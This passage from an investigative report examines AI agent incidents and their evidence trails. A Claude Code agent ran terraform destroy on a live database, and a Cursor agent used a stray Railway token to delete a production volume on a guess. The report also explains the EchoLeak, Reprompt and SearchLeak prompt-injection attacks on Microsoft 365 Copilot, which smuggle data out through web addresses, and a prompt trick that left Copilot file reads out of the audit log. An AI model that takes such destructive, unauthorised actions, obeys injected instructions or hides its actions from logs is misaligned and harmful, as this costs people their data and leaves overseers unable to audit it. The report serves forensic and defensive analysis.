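State files make good evidence because each one lists the real identifiers of the resources it covers, an identifier for the series of files it belongs to, and a counter that rises with every change. Terraform also saves the previous version alongside the current one. An investigator could confirm the swap without relying on anyone's memory by matching the database's identifier in the old file with the one in AWS's deletion record. Grigorev describes the swap but doesn't reproduce the files, which often contain passwords.

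Some other details depend on his memory, and his two accounts don't quite agree:

- In the postmortem, the agent announces that it will run `terraform destroy`. In the Rootly interview it asks, "how about I just run terraform destroy?" Either he answered yes or he watched and did nothing.
- In the interview he recalls telling the agent not to touch production and to show him a list before deleting anything. The postmortem has only the request to identify the duplicates and his wish to delete nothing else.
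- His times are approximate. The timeline has the deletion at about 11 pm and the restored platform online at about 10 pm the next day, while the text puts the restored snapshot "exactly 24 hours" after the deletion.
- He writes that the command removed "more than just the temporary duplicates". With the old state file in place, Terraform should have left any remaining duplicates alone.

The session transcript would settle the first two points, which matter for assigning blame. If he asked for a list and the agent never produced one, the agent broke an explicit instruction. The postmortem is probably more reliable on the wording of the proposal, because its version is longer and more technical and he published it within days, whereas the interview sounds like a story he had told before.

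Even Grigorev's account isn't detailed enough to recreate the agent's decision. Wang and colleagues rebuilt a case of `terraform destroy` with an old state file and ran it three times each in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Neither agent caused any harm, possibly because the account leaves out much of the session before the command.

### How Grigorev and his readers assigned the blame

Grigorev wrote, "This incident was my fault." He had handed the agent commands that he should have reviewed, relied on backups he had never fully tested, and left the database too easy to delete. In the interview he again declined to blame Claude, because he had seen the command and not stopped it. But he said he would never have unpacked the live state file into that folder and then run destroy if he had been working by hand.

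Most readers agreed that Grigorev was at fault, and many were harsher about it. The first commenter in the thread dsr12 opened wrote that Terraform separates `plan` from `apply` so that somebody can read the plan before applying it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* presented the incident as a case of improper supervision. The AI Incident Database lists Anthropic as the developer, Grigorev as the deployer, and DataTalks.Club and its users as the parties harmed. Anthropic had not responded to *Fortune* when Nolan's article appeared.

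Commenters disagreed most sharply over whether Claude should have refused. One commenter on frontpage argued that the user made the error if Claude is only a development tool. But if Claude is a replacement for engineers, as he thought the marketing implied, it should have kept objecting and checked the backups first, as an experienced engineer would have. Others replied that Claude did object and Grigorev ignored it.

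The objection on record was to sharing one setup between two sites, so that reply is weaker evidence than it seems. Neither of Grigorev's accounts mentions a warning before the destroy command. By then the agent had unpacked the archive itself, so its session contained the step that Grigorev had missed. In the terms used by Ezell and colleagues, this looks like an error of understanding, or of observation if the agent never checked which state file it was using. Grigorev was responsible for letting an agent run unsupervised with access to a live system. But he had agreed to delete duplicates, so his consent doesn't fully account for what the agent did.

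### What he changed

While he waited for AWS, Grigorev moved the state file to AWS's online storage and switched on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. He set up backups that remain if the database is deleted. An automated job now builds a new database from the latest backup every night and runs a simple query to check that it works. He also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. He would read every plan and run every destructive command himself.

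By the time of the Rootly interview, he had given the new site its own Terraform project but kept both sites in one AWS account. He said separate accounts for development and production would have made the accident technically impossible but were too much overhead for one person. He doubted that blocking particular commands would work, and had read of a case in which Codex, blocked from running a delete command, wrote a Python script that did the same thing. He thought the agent should have no way to reach production for anything serious, though he accepted the risk for his own site.

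## A Cursor agent deletes PocketOS's data at Railway, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database with a single request to Railway, the cloud platform that hosted it. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says nobody at his company asked the agent to delete anything, whereas Grigorev had seen and accepted the command that destroyed his platform.

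Four companies were involved. PocketOS operated the agent, which Anysphere supplied through its coding tool, Cursor. Anthropic made the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Railway ran the platform. Crane gave PocketOS's account on X the day after the deletion, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Abdelwahab gave Railway's a few days later, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Anysphere and Anthropic had not replied to questions when Decrypt published Nelson's *AI Agent Deletes Startup’s Database In 9 Seconds, Founder Says*, and neither appears to have released an account since.

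Some early coverage confused Anthropic with Cursor's maker. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, wrote that Anthropic operates Cursor. Crane's post distinguishes the two, and Stratechery's *Anysphere* lists its Cursor coverage under the name of the company that built the tool. SpaceX has since acquired Cursor. The mistake matters for blame because Cursor's maker, not Anthropic, decides when the tool pauses to ask the user for approval.

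### The deletion

The agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Crane doesn't say which credentials failed to match. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, the disk that holds a service's data. It needed a token for this and found one in a file that Crane calls completely unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove custom domains (its services' web addresses) through Railway's command-line tool.

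The agent then used `curl`, a common program for sending web requests, to call Railway's API. The request contained the token, one instruction (`volumeDelete`) and a volume's identifier, but didn't name an environment. The identifier belonged to the production volume, which Railway's software deleted immediately.

Neither account explains where the agent got that identifier, which is the biggest gap in the story. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the environments shared the volume. It may have picked the wrong identifier from a list, or staging and production may have shared a volume, in which case PocketOS's setup was partly at fault. The session would show which command returned the identifier and how the output labelled it, but Crane published only the final request and the agent's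 explanation.

The nine-second figure in the headlines also comes from Crane. He applied it only to the API call and published no timestamps to support it. Railway doesn't mention the figure in its account.

### A token for web addresses that could delete disks

TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reported that PocketOS allowed the agent to run with production-level access, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation wrote that the developer gave it that access. The first-hand accounts don't support this. Crane and Abdelwahab agree that the agent found a stored token and used it. PocketOS was careless with the token, which is different from deliberately giving an agent unrestricted access to a live system.

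Crane describes a command-line token for managing domains, while Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) describes a long-lived, account-scoped token on a developer's machine. Both descriptions are probably accurate, since Crane describes the token's purpose and Railway describes what it could do.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree more seriously about whether PocketOS could have created a safer token. Crane wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything, and that customers cannot limit a token by operation, environment or resource. This is partly wrong, because Railway's *Public API* lists account tokens, which reach everything the user can reach; workspace tokens, which reach one workspace; and project tokens, which reach a single environment in one project. Abdelwahab says that a token type with the right scope already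 existed when PocketOS created its token.

Crane was right about operations, though, because none of these tokens is restricted to one type, such as editing domains. A project token for staging would not have given access to the live volume. But if PocketOS needed to manage its live service's domains, even the narrowest suitable token would have given access to the production environment, and nothing in the documentation suggests that it would have blocked `volumeDelete`.

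Customers could also easily create the broadest token by accident. Months before the deletion, jjao told other customers in *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working* that leaving the workspace field blank produced an account-wide token, and called this slightly unintuitive. Another customer, wuguishifu, described properly scoped tokens as a basic requirement in *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN returns "Unauthorized"*. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process didn't make the right choice obvious.

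### Why Railway's software accepted the request

When a request arrives, the API has to check whether the token is valid and whether its scope covers the target. This request passed both checks. The API could not check whether the token was being used for its intended purpose, because the token did not record PocketOS's decision to use it only for domains. Abdelwahab writes that the API treated the request like one from an automated deployment script, and such a script may have good reason to delete a volume.

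So whether the deletion was "authorised" depends on whose rules apply. By Railway's rules the account holder's token authorised it. At PocketOS, nobody had.

Broad tokens make accidents worse and attribution harder because they permit so many actions. If the token had covered only domains, Railway's software would have rejected the deletion, and the rejected request would have been a clear sign of misuse. With an account token, the deletion looks like any other. If several scripts share the token, investigators may also be unable to tell which program sent the request.

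According to Railway's *Audit Logs*, customers can look up each event and its time, workspace, project, environment, actor and details of the change. The actor can be a user, Railway's staff or Railway's automated system. Agents have no category of their own, so a deletion like this one would presumably appear under a user. When Railway announced the feature in its *Feedback*, it told customers they would "know who made the change", but if an agent used someone's token, they would know only whose token it was.

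Even that entry may not last, because Railway keeps audit logs for 48 hours on its cheapest plans, 30 days on its Pro plan and 18 months for large customers. PocketOS's plan isn't public. Crane published his post more than 30 hours after the deletion, so on one of the cheapest plans the entry would have had less than 18 hours left.

### Two restores

Crane thought the backups had been deleted with the volume. Railway's documentation included the warning that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and he took this to mean that Railway stored backups on the same disk as the volume. The newest backup he could recover was three months old. PocketOS restored it and spent Saturday rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails, while customers were arriving at rental companies to collect cars. Some newer clients were missing from the restored database, but Stripe, the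 payment service, continued to bill them.

Railway then restored the lost data from a copy that Crane couldn't see, much as AWS had done for Grigorev. Abdelwahab distinguishes the backups that customers schedule from "disaster backups", which Railway keeps offsite for everyone. He says the agent's request set off a cascading delete that made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. That may understate the damage, because he adds that Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well, which implies that the request had deleted some. He doesn't say which type Railway restored from.

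Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, told Nelson that the company recovered the data 30 minutes after he contacted Crane. The long wait before that was Railway's mistake. Crane's original appeal circulated in direct messages, a support engineer assumed a colleague was handling it, and the ticket lapsed for more than 24 hours. In his post, Crane says he alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes and quotes Cooper's reply: "That 1000% shouldn't be possible." He also complains there that Cooper had not responded publicly.

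Press accounts mixed up the two restores. Nelson credits Railway with recovering the three-month-old backup and says significant gaps remained, which appears to combine Crane's position on Saturday with Cooper's later statement. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, records "significant data loss". Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery, but the main evidence that nothing is missing is Railway's own account.

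### What PocketOS and Railway could each prove

PocketOS had the agent's session and Railway had the API and account records. Neither set was enough without the other.

| Question | PocketOS, from the session | Railway, from its own records |
|---|---|---|
| What sent the request? | The agent, as a recorded tool call | Someone or something with a valid token |
| Why? | Any reasoning the agent wrote before acting | No evidence |
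| What did the token allow? | No evidence, beyond what PocketOS intended | Everything in the account |
| Which environment was the volume in? | Whatever earlier commands had returned | Production |
| Did a backup survive? | None that the customer could see | Yes |

An investigator could match the two sets of records using the volume's identifier and the time of the request, but the companies seem to have relied on each other's public statements. The request Crane published doesn't identify the sender as an agent, so Railway probably learned from him that it was one. Crane learned what the token could do only after the agent had used it.

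Crane treats the agent's explanation as proof of motive, calling it "the agent on the record, in writing". As with Replit's agent, an apology written afterwards proves little, but part of this one can be checked. The agent quoted a rule against destructive "git commands" that the user hasn't requested, and said it had broken that rule. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, but the agent deleted the volume through Railway's API, so the rule as quoted didn't cover what it had done. Crane says the quoted rules are consistent with Cursor's documented system prompt and PocketOS's own project rules. If so, the written safeguards were weaker than Crane assumed and the agent's explanation implied.

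### Four companies and the blame

Crane also started a Hacker News thread, *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below*. He argued that PocketOS had followed all of Cursor's rules, believed it had protected its keys, and trusted the backups of a widely used host. Many commenters replied that he had left a powerful token in plain text where an agent could read it, and had no recent copy of his data outside Railway. The criticism about backups is harder to answer. Railway's confusing process helps explain the token, but a company whose customers can't operate without its database needs an independent copy whether or not it uses AI.

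Railway's best argument is that the token was valid, tokens with narrower permissions existed, and automated scripts depend on the API carrying out the requests it receives. Crane wanted a confirmation step, but one commenter asked where anyone would type "DELETE" in an API request, and another pointed out that an agent would just send the word. A host can also protect data without a confirmation step. AWS lets customers lock a resource so that deleting it takes a separate request to remove the lock, and Railway already delayed deletions made through its dashboard by 48 hours. A Railway employee confirmed in a support thread, sungkhum's *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, that the API call had skipped this delay.

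That omission is the strongest point against Railway, partly because the company had previously advertised the 48-hour grace period and blamed accidental deletions on tools, not on users' lack of skill (Abdelwahab, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*). After the incident, Cooper described a "rogue customer AI" calling a legacy endpoint.

Against Cursor, Crane cites documentation that advertises guardrails that can stop commands from destroying a production system. He also cites a bug, acknowledged by a Cursor employee in December 2025, in a mode that should prevent the agent from changing anything. He doesn't say whether PocketOS was using this mode or how it had set Cursor's approval prompts. A commenter recalled that Cursor asks before it runs such commands unless the user has clicked "Always Allow". Cursor's maker has a good defence if PocketOS had clicked it, but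 a poor one if Cursor ran the request without asking and without that permission. The session record and the settings would show which happened, but neither is public.

Crane left the question of Anthropic's responsibility for a later post. One commenter objected that the model had chosen the command and Cursor had only carried it out. Anthropic could reasonably defend the outcome by saying that it controlled neither the token nor the software that executed the request, but this doesn't explain why the model looked for a credential nobody had given it for the task and used it on a guess.

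The AI Incident Database lists PocketOS as both deployer and harmed party, and Crane personally as a deployer. In the SaaStr case, it named Replit as the deployer, although Lemkin, like Crane, was running an agent on someone else's platform. Crane said he had contacted lawyers, but liability limits in the vendors' contracts may affect any claim more than who was at fault.

### What changed afterwards

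Crane's post lists five demands for vendors, including tokens that can be restricted to specific operations and backups stored away from the original data. It doesn't mention any change to how PocketOS handles keys or backups. Cursor and Anthropic don't appear to have announced changes in response.

Railway extended the 48-hour delay to volume deletions through the API and to the backups, and promised to make token scopes clearer. The delay protects customers whether a human or software requests the deletion, but it doesn't help anyone identify the sender. Railway later instructed agents to choose the narrowest token that does the job and never to write a token into source code. An agent can ignore these instructions, just as it can ignore the ones PocketOS had written.

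Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's own connections for agents, which keep no tokens on disk and let the user choose which projects an agent can reach. He claims that the connections' fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, and says the agent built into Railway's dashboard holds destructive changes for the user's review. But a customer, johanstivenrengifo, wrote in the thread *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* that he had asked the built-in agent to analyse a connection error, and that it deleted his database and its disk and set up an empty replacement. He posted no logs, and the thread closed without a public reply from Railway.

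## EchoLeak and later data-theft flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Grigorev and Crane soon knew that their databases were gone, but the owner of leaked data may never notice the theft, because the original stays where it was. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, made this kind of theft possible. Aim Labs, the research arm of the security company Aim Security, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft announced on 11 June that it had fixed the flaw. The public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Researchers demonstrated the attack, but it has no known victims.

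Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and other office programs. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the emails, files and chats the employee can open and adds the most relevant passages to the model's input.

### How the demonstration worked

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is Aim's own account of the attack. An attacker sends an employee an email that contains hidden instructions. Aim's email got past Microsoft's filter for prompt injections. The instructions take effect only when the employee asks Copilot an ordinary question and the search picks out the email as relevant. The model then receives the email alongside the company's own documents and follows the attacker's instructions, writing private data into a web address in its answer. The employee's browser requests that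 address while displaying the answer. The request goes to a Microsoft service that the browser trusts, and from there the data reaches the attacker. Aim could also make Copilot leave the email out of the sources it cited.

Aim called this a "zero-click" attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything, but they do have to use Copilot. Goldman (2025) writes in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Copilot scans emails in the background, but in Ravia's first-hand account, Copilot retrieves the email to answer a question. Ravia's version would be easier to investigate, because a question leaves a record with a user and a time.

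Willison (2025), in a blog post with the same title as Ravia's, found the attack less novel because he had seen the same basic attack on a dozen products. It works wherever a system combines access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out.

### The evidence behind "no customers affected"

A Microsoft spokesperson told Goldman that Aim had reported the flaw "so it could be addressed before our customers were impacted". exploitDog's catalogue page *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's advisory, which has "No" in its exploitation field.

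Aim made a weaker claim than Microsoft. Ravia wrote that the lab was "not aware of any customers being impacted to date", and attributed the statement that there were none to Microsoft. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Cybersecurity Dive that there was no evidence of anyone targeting customers. Aim sells protection against such attacks and would have gained from naming a real victim, so its statement that it knew of none is credible. But it could see only its own tests, not other companies' mailboxes.

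The claim that EchoLeak had not been exploited became firmer as others repeated it. In the main text of *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft reported no evidence of attacks. In their timeline, they write that later analyses confirmed the "absence of in-the-wild exploitation", citing Aim. Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the flaw's public record, shows that someone entered "Exploitation: none" half an hour after the description first appeared. That was probably too soon for a separate investigation, and in that rating scheme "none" means only that no exploitation is known.

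"No evidence of exploitation" can describe a thorough search that found nothing, or no search at all. Its value depends on how likely the search was to find a theft. If that probability is $d$, and the search raises no false alarms, a clean result changes the odds that a theft took place as follows:

$$\text{odds after the search} = (1 - d) \times \text{odds before}$$

When a search finds no sign of theft, the odds that one occurred fall to a tenth of what they were if the search would catch nine thefts in ten, but only to nine-tenths if it would catch one in ten.

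Microsoft does not appear to have published what it searched, how far back its logs went or what it found. It was in a good position to search well, because it ran the mailboxes, Copilot and the service that passed the data on. Three kinds of provider record could support its statement:

- the relaying service's log, with the outside addresses it contacted and the requests that prompted it to do so
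- stored Copilot answers that contain web addresses like the one in Aim's demonstration
- emails in customers' mailboxes that resemble Aim's

The relay log would be the best of these, since every theft by this route had to pass through the service. If the log covered the whole time the flaw existed, and Microsoft traced every matching request to Aim's tests, that would nearly prove that nobody else had used the route.

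Other routes would need their own searches. Ravia describes several versions of the attack, including one that sent the data out through a different Microsoft service. The searches would also need to cover a long period. Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further problems in May, and the flaw may have existed well before Aim discovered it in January. If Microsoft's logs for the relaying service went back only a month or two, a search in June that found nothing would not show whether anyone had used the flaw in the winter.

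None of this suggests Microsoft was wrong. Prompt injection is rare among the real harms in Wang and colleagues' catalogue, and Aim needed about three months to work out how to attack Copilot. But a theft of this kind would seldom come to light by itself, so the lack of customer complaints is only weak evidence that none occurred.

A customer could at least check its own settings, although Aim gave conflicting advice about them. Ravia wrote that, as far as the lab knew, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Aim Security's Q&A page, *EchoLeak*, says organisations can stop Copilot from using external emails. Companies that had done so before 2025 were probably safer, but most had presumably kept the default, which Aim says left them at risk.

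### An imagined victim investigates

In this invented example, Marta is a finance manager at an engineering firm. On 3 March 2025, while the flaw is still unpatched, she receives an unsolicited email from a consultancy. On 10 March she asks Copilot how to claim for a train ticket. The answer is correct but ends with what looks like a broken link. In June her firm's security team reads about EchoLeak and wants to know whether anyone stole data from Marta's account.

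The firm's mail log shows when the consultancy's email arrived and which address sent it. If nobody has deleted the email, the team can read it. But the team doesn't yet know which email to look for. Marta has received thousands, and one that got past Microsoft's filter may look like ordinary business correspondence. Even if the team finds the email, the mail record proves only that it arrived. The attacker could have opened the sender's account under any name.

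**The Copilot interaction record.** Microsoft's audit log is a better place for the team to start. According to Microsoft's documentation, each record covers one exchange with Copilot and lists the user, the time, the application and every resource that Copilot accessed, including the identifiers of emails. The team can therefore list all the outside emails that Copilot read on Marta's behalf, which are far fewer than the emails in her inbox.

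If the record for 10 March lists the consultancy's email, the team knows that Copilot read it. The record also narrows down what the attacker could have taken, because the stolen data had to be in the model's input. Besides the listed files and emails, that input could include Marta's earlier chat with Copilot and details such as her name and her employer's.

However, the record would look the same if the model had read the instructions but not followed them. Copilot reads outside emails in normal use. Each listed resource also has a field showing whether Microsoft's filter detected a prompt injection in it, but here the field would presumably read "false", because the attack depended on getting past the filter.

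The attack would not show up as unusual activity either. Microsoft's June 2026 playbook for investigating Copilot incidents treats more than 50 Copilot events per user in an hour as worth checking, according to TechInformed's summary, but Marta asked only one question.

The interaction record may also be incomplete, or missing if the firm hadn't switched on auditing. According to a Microsoft training page, the records don't identify the device, and Copilot use in Teams isn't audited when transcripts are off. Some records also omitted files Copilot had read, a fault Microsoft has since fixed, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Blocks Graph Access to Non-IPM Folders*. The documentation describes today's records, and those from March 2025 may have had fewer fields.

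**The stored prompt and response.** The audit log doesn't contain the text of Marta's question or Copilot's answer. Microsoft keeps both in a hidden folder of her mailbox, according to *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026). Investigators have to retrieve the text with a separate legal-search tool. A keyword search there returns only the messages that contain the keyword, unless the investigator asks for everything within 12 hours before or after a match.

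This record is the most likely to show what the attacker took. According to Microsoft's retention documentation, stored responses include links. If the answer of 10 March contains a web address with a salary figure in it, the team has strong evidence that the model followed the attacker's instructions, and it knows which data the model selected. The team would first have to test whether the stored copy keeps such an address in full or only the text that Marta saw.

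The team has the question and answer, and it can read the consultancy's email and open the listed files. It still can't reconstruct the full model input because it can't see exactly which passages the software gave to the model.

A deletion policy could remove even this much. If the firm deletes Copilot conversations after 60 days, the exchange of 10 March would disappear in early May, a month before Aim and Microsoft disclosed the flaw. They had good reason to wait for Microsoft's fix, since publishing earlier would have helped attackers, but the delay meant that some customers would have lost the evidence before they knew they needed it.

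The firm's web filter may have logged every site that Marta's browser contacted. The log for 10 March would show a connection to a Microsoft address seconds after she asked her question, among hundreds of other connections that day. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so the log would contain only the site's name, not the rest of the address, which held the data. Only a firm that decrypts and inspects its employees' traffic would have the full address. If Marta was working from home without the firm's filter, there may be no log.

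The sources differ on how the data travelled from Microsoft to the attacker. Willison describes a redirect, in which Microsoft's service sends the browser on to another site. The firm's log would then show a connection to an unfamiliar address, a valuable clue. Ravia says Microsoft's server contacts the outside site itself, so the firm's log would show nothing after the connection to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral leave both possibilities open. Ravia is more likely to be right, because his team built the attack and he notes that the browser wouldn't have followed a redirect here.

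If all the records survived, the team could match them by time and identifier to show that the email arrived, that Copilot read it, that the answer contained private data in a web address, and that Marta's browser contacted Microsoft a moment later. The team could confirm that the data reached the attacker only from Microsoft's relay log or the attacker's server.

The firm could, though, use the exact time and the address from the stored answer to ask Microsoft whether its service had contacted that site for Marta's browser on 10 March. An answer would be more useful to the firm than a general assurance about all customers. AWS and Railway both found backups that their customers couldn't see, and Microsoft may similarly hold a record that would settle the question.

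### Reprompt and SearchLeak

The security company Varonis later disclosed two more ways to steal data through Copilot. Both begin when the victim clicks a link to a genuine Microsoft site. The link contains instructions, and Copilot carries them out as if the victim had typed them.

| | EchoLeak | Reprompt | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by | Aim Labs | Varonis | Varonis |
| Product | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Copilot Personal | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search |
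| How it starts | An email, then an ordinary question | One click on a link | One click on a link |
| Fixed | May 2025 | January 2026 | By June 2026 |
| Catalogue number | CVE-2025-32711 | None given by Varonis | CVE-2026-42824 |
| Statement on real attacks | Microsoft: not exploited | None from Varonis | Microsoft: no evidence of malicious use |

Reprompt affected only the consumer version of Copilot, and Varonis' *Reprompt* states that business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot were not affected. After the first click, the attacker's server could keep sending Copilot new instructions, each based on the previous answer. An investigator who found the original link would therefore know how the theft began but not what the attacker took. Varonis doesn't say whether anyone had used the flaw. It reported Reprompt to Microsoft in August 2025, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft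 link could have drained your inbox*, and the flaw stayed open for about five months after that.

In Varonis' *SearchLeak* (15 June 2026), the researcher Dolev Taler showed how a flaw affecting businesses let an attacker use a link to make Copilot search the victim's emails, calendar and files and send back what it found. As with EchoLeak, the browser's request went to a Microsoft service, in this case Bing, which contacted the attacker's server.

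Some reports confused the flaws. *Microsoft Addresses Critical EchoLeak Vulnerability in M365 Copilot AI* (Miller, 2026), published the day after Varonis announced SearchLeak, described a recent fix but gave EchoLeak's name, CVE number and severity. A security team that relied on that article would look for a malicious email instead of a link, and might search records from the wrong year.

Because of this difference, SearchLeak would probably leave more evidence with the customer. If Marta had clicked on a SearchLeak link, the attacker's instructions should be in her stored prompts and perhaps her browser history. Varonis advises security teams to look for links to Copilot Search that contain such instructions. But the prompt would be stored under Marta's name, as though she had written it. To show that she hadn't, the team would need the message that contained the link or a browser record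 of the click. Again, only Microsoft would be able to see the final step, from Bing to the attacker.

The public evidence about real SearchLeak attacks is as thin as it was for EchoLeak. The Next Web reports that Microsoft has no evidence of malicious use, but in the same paragraph makes the stronger claim that Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone exploited it. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) states more exactly that Varonis presented a demonstration, not an attack it had observed. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), another AI-generated entry, says that the flaw "allowed attackers" to steal data, which a reader could easily take to mean that attackers had done so.

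Official ratings don't help much. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) lists Microsoft's ratings for SearchLeak, which are "Not Exploited" for the flaw and "Unproven" for the exploit code. EchoLeak's record has the same "unproven" rating, although Aim had given Microsoft a working demonstration months earlier. The rating may mean only that nobody had published exploit code when Microsoft assigned it.

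Sources also disagree on SearchLeak's severity. The Hacker News reports a score of 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US government's vulnerability database, while The Next Web reports 6.5 from both. STAR Labs lists 7.5, with user interaction set to "none". SearchLeak required a click, and the standard formula gives 6.5 when an attack needs user action, so 6.5 looks right. Both scores rate what the flaw would let an attacker do, so neither is evidence of whether anyone exploited it.

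In July 2026, The Information's *New Microsoft Copilot Security Flaws Show How AI Can Leak Customer Secrets* reported two further flaws, found by different security companies. One of the companies, Rubrik, had told Microsoft in April about an attack that began with a malicious Word document. The attack sent files out through the closed-off environment where Copilot runs code, which was supposed to have no internet connection. Microsoft fixed this flaw soon afterwards. The Information withheld the details of the other flaw because it wasn't clear whether Microsoft had fixed it. The publication couldn't establish whether either flaw had affected customers.

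Joe Hladik, a researcher at Rubrik, said the attack wouldn't have looked suspicious in Copilot's logs, so customers had no way to detect it. Microsoft replied that customers can view Copilot's activity in its audit tool, but did not immediately say whether those logs cover the environment that Rubrik's attack used.

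## Copilot file reads missing from Microsoft's audit log

Microsoft directs customers to its audit tool to find out what Copilot has done. For about a year, and perhaps longer, Copilot could read a file without that file appearing in the tool's records.

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, was testing software that depends on the audit log when he noticed that the log sometimes left out a file Copilot had used. He then found that he could cause the omission by asking Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it. According to his account, Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, this worked on any file, whether or not Copilot had opened it for him before.

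Korman had found the fault without looking for it, so he concluded that any company using Copilot probably had an incomplete log. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody has published how often Copilot's file reads go unlogged. Korman also couldn't show an example of the fault happening by accident, because Copilot had shortened his chat history.

### What the record normally contains

Suppose Tomas, a sales manager at a packaging company, asks Copilot on 20 May 2025 to summarise a confidential price list. The exchange produces one interaction record. Its main fields would look like this:

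| Field | Ordinary request | Request that adds "don't link to the file" |
|---|---|---|
| User | Tomas's account | Same |
| Time | 20 May 2025, 14:12 | Same |
| Application | Copilot Chat | Same |
| Thread | Identifier of the conversation | Same |
| Messages | Identifiers of the prompt and the answer, without their text | Same |
| Accessed resources | "Price list 2025.docx", its address, its sensitivity label and the action "read" | Empty |

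According to Microsoft, the last field can also show whether the action succeeded and whether a policy restricted it. Without the file's entry, an investigator loses those details too.

Accounts differ on how much was missing. Korman wrote that the audit log was "empty", and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* describes file access without any log entry. heise online's *AI assistant* describes an empty entry. Tony Redmond, who writes about administering Microsoft 365, says in Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* that the record failed to capture the file's name. The table follows Redmond, whose description is the most specific. If he is right, investigators can still use the time and user in the record to look for the stored conversation. If the whole record was missing, they may not know the conversation exists.

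They couldn't find the read elsewhere in the audit log either. When a person opens a file in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-storage service, the log gets a "FileAccessed" event. Reads by Copilot appear only in the interaction record. Korman thinks this is the right design, because the person didn't open the file directly, but the design left no second entry to compare with the interaction record.

heise online's headline says that Copilot "falsified" the logs. None of the accounts describes a false entry, only omissions, so the files that the log does name remain good evidence.

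### No CVE and no notice to customers

Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft at once. On 10 July, he found that Copilot's behaviour had changed, while Microsoft's tracking page still showed that staff were trying to reproduce the problem. On 2 August, Microsoft told him it would release a full fix on 17 August and he could publish the day after. On 14 August, it told him it did not plan to disclose the flaw. His article appeared on 19 August.

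Microsoft also declined to issue a CVE number for the flaw, and gave two reasons. It first said that CVEs are for fixes that customers must act on, whereas Copilot would update automatically. Microsoft had told The Record the same thing in an earlier dispute over cloud flaws. But it had since changed the rule in *Toward greater transparency* (2024), where it promised to issue CVEs for critical cloud flaws whether or not customers have to act (quoted in TechBriefly, 2025).

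When Korman pointed this out, Microsoft replied that it had rated the flaw "important", which is below "critical". He concedes that this second reason fits the policy. EchoLeak had received a CVE two months earlier, though Microsoft also fixed it without any action by customers. A 2026 information leak in Copilot received one too, and Microsoft said in its notice that customers did not need to do anything.

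Korman objected that severity is the wrong test, because organisations covered by HIPAA, the US health privacy law, may rely on this log to meet their legal duties, and courts use audit logs as evidence. Redmond agreed that the gap undermined the credibility of the audit system, but he treated it as a fault that Microsoft had fixed. He tested the fix by asking Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it or citing it, and the new audit record listed the files Copilot had reviewed.

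Korman has the stronger argument about whether Microsoft should have notified customers. Microsoft was right that customers had no software to install, but fixing a log doesn't restore the entries it has already missed. A company that had based decisions on the log needed to revisit them, and could do so only if somebody told it about the gap.

### How far back the gap goes

Korman later added that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had found the flaw before him. Bargury had described it at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. According to its abstract, *Living off Microsoft Copilot* (Bargury, Sharbat and colleagues, 2024) would include advice on protecting against malicious insiders who have access to Copilot. Korman writes that Bargury "disclosed it", which could mean that he reported it to Microsoft or only that he gave the talk. Either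 way, anyone who followed the conference could have learned the method a year before the fix.

The affected period therefore began by August 2024 and ended at some point between 10 July and 17 August 2025. Nobody outside Microsoft seems to know exactly when it began. The AI Incident Database gives the incident date as 4 July 2025, the day of Korman's discovery. An investigator who took that date as the start would trust at least eleven months of unreliable records.

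### One employee accused and another cleared

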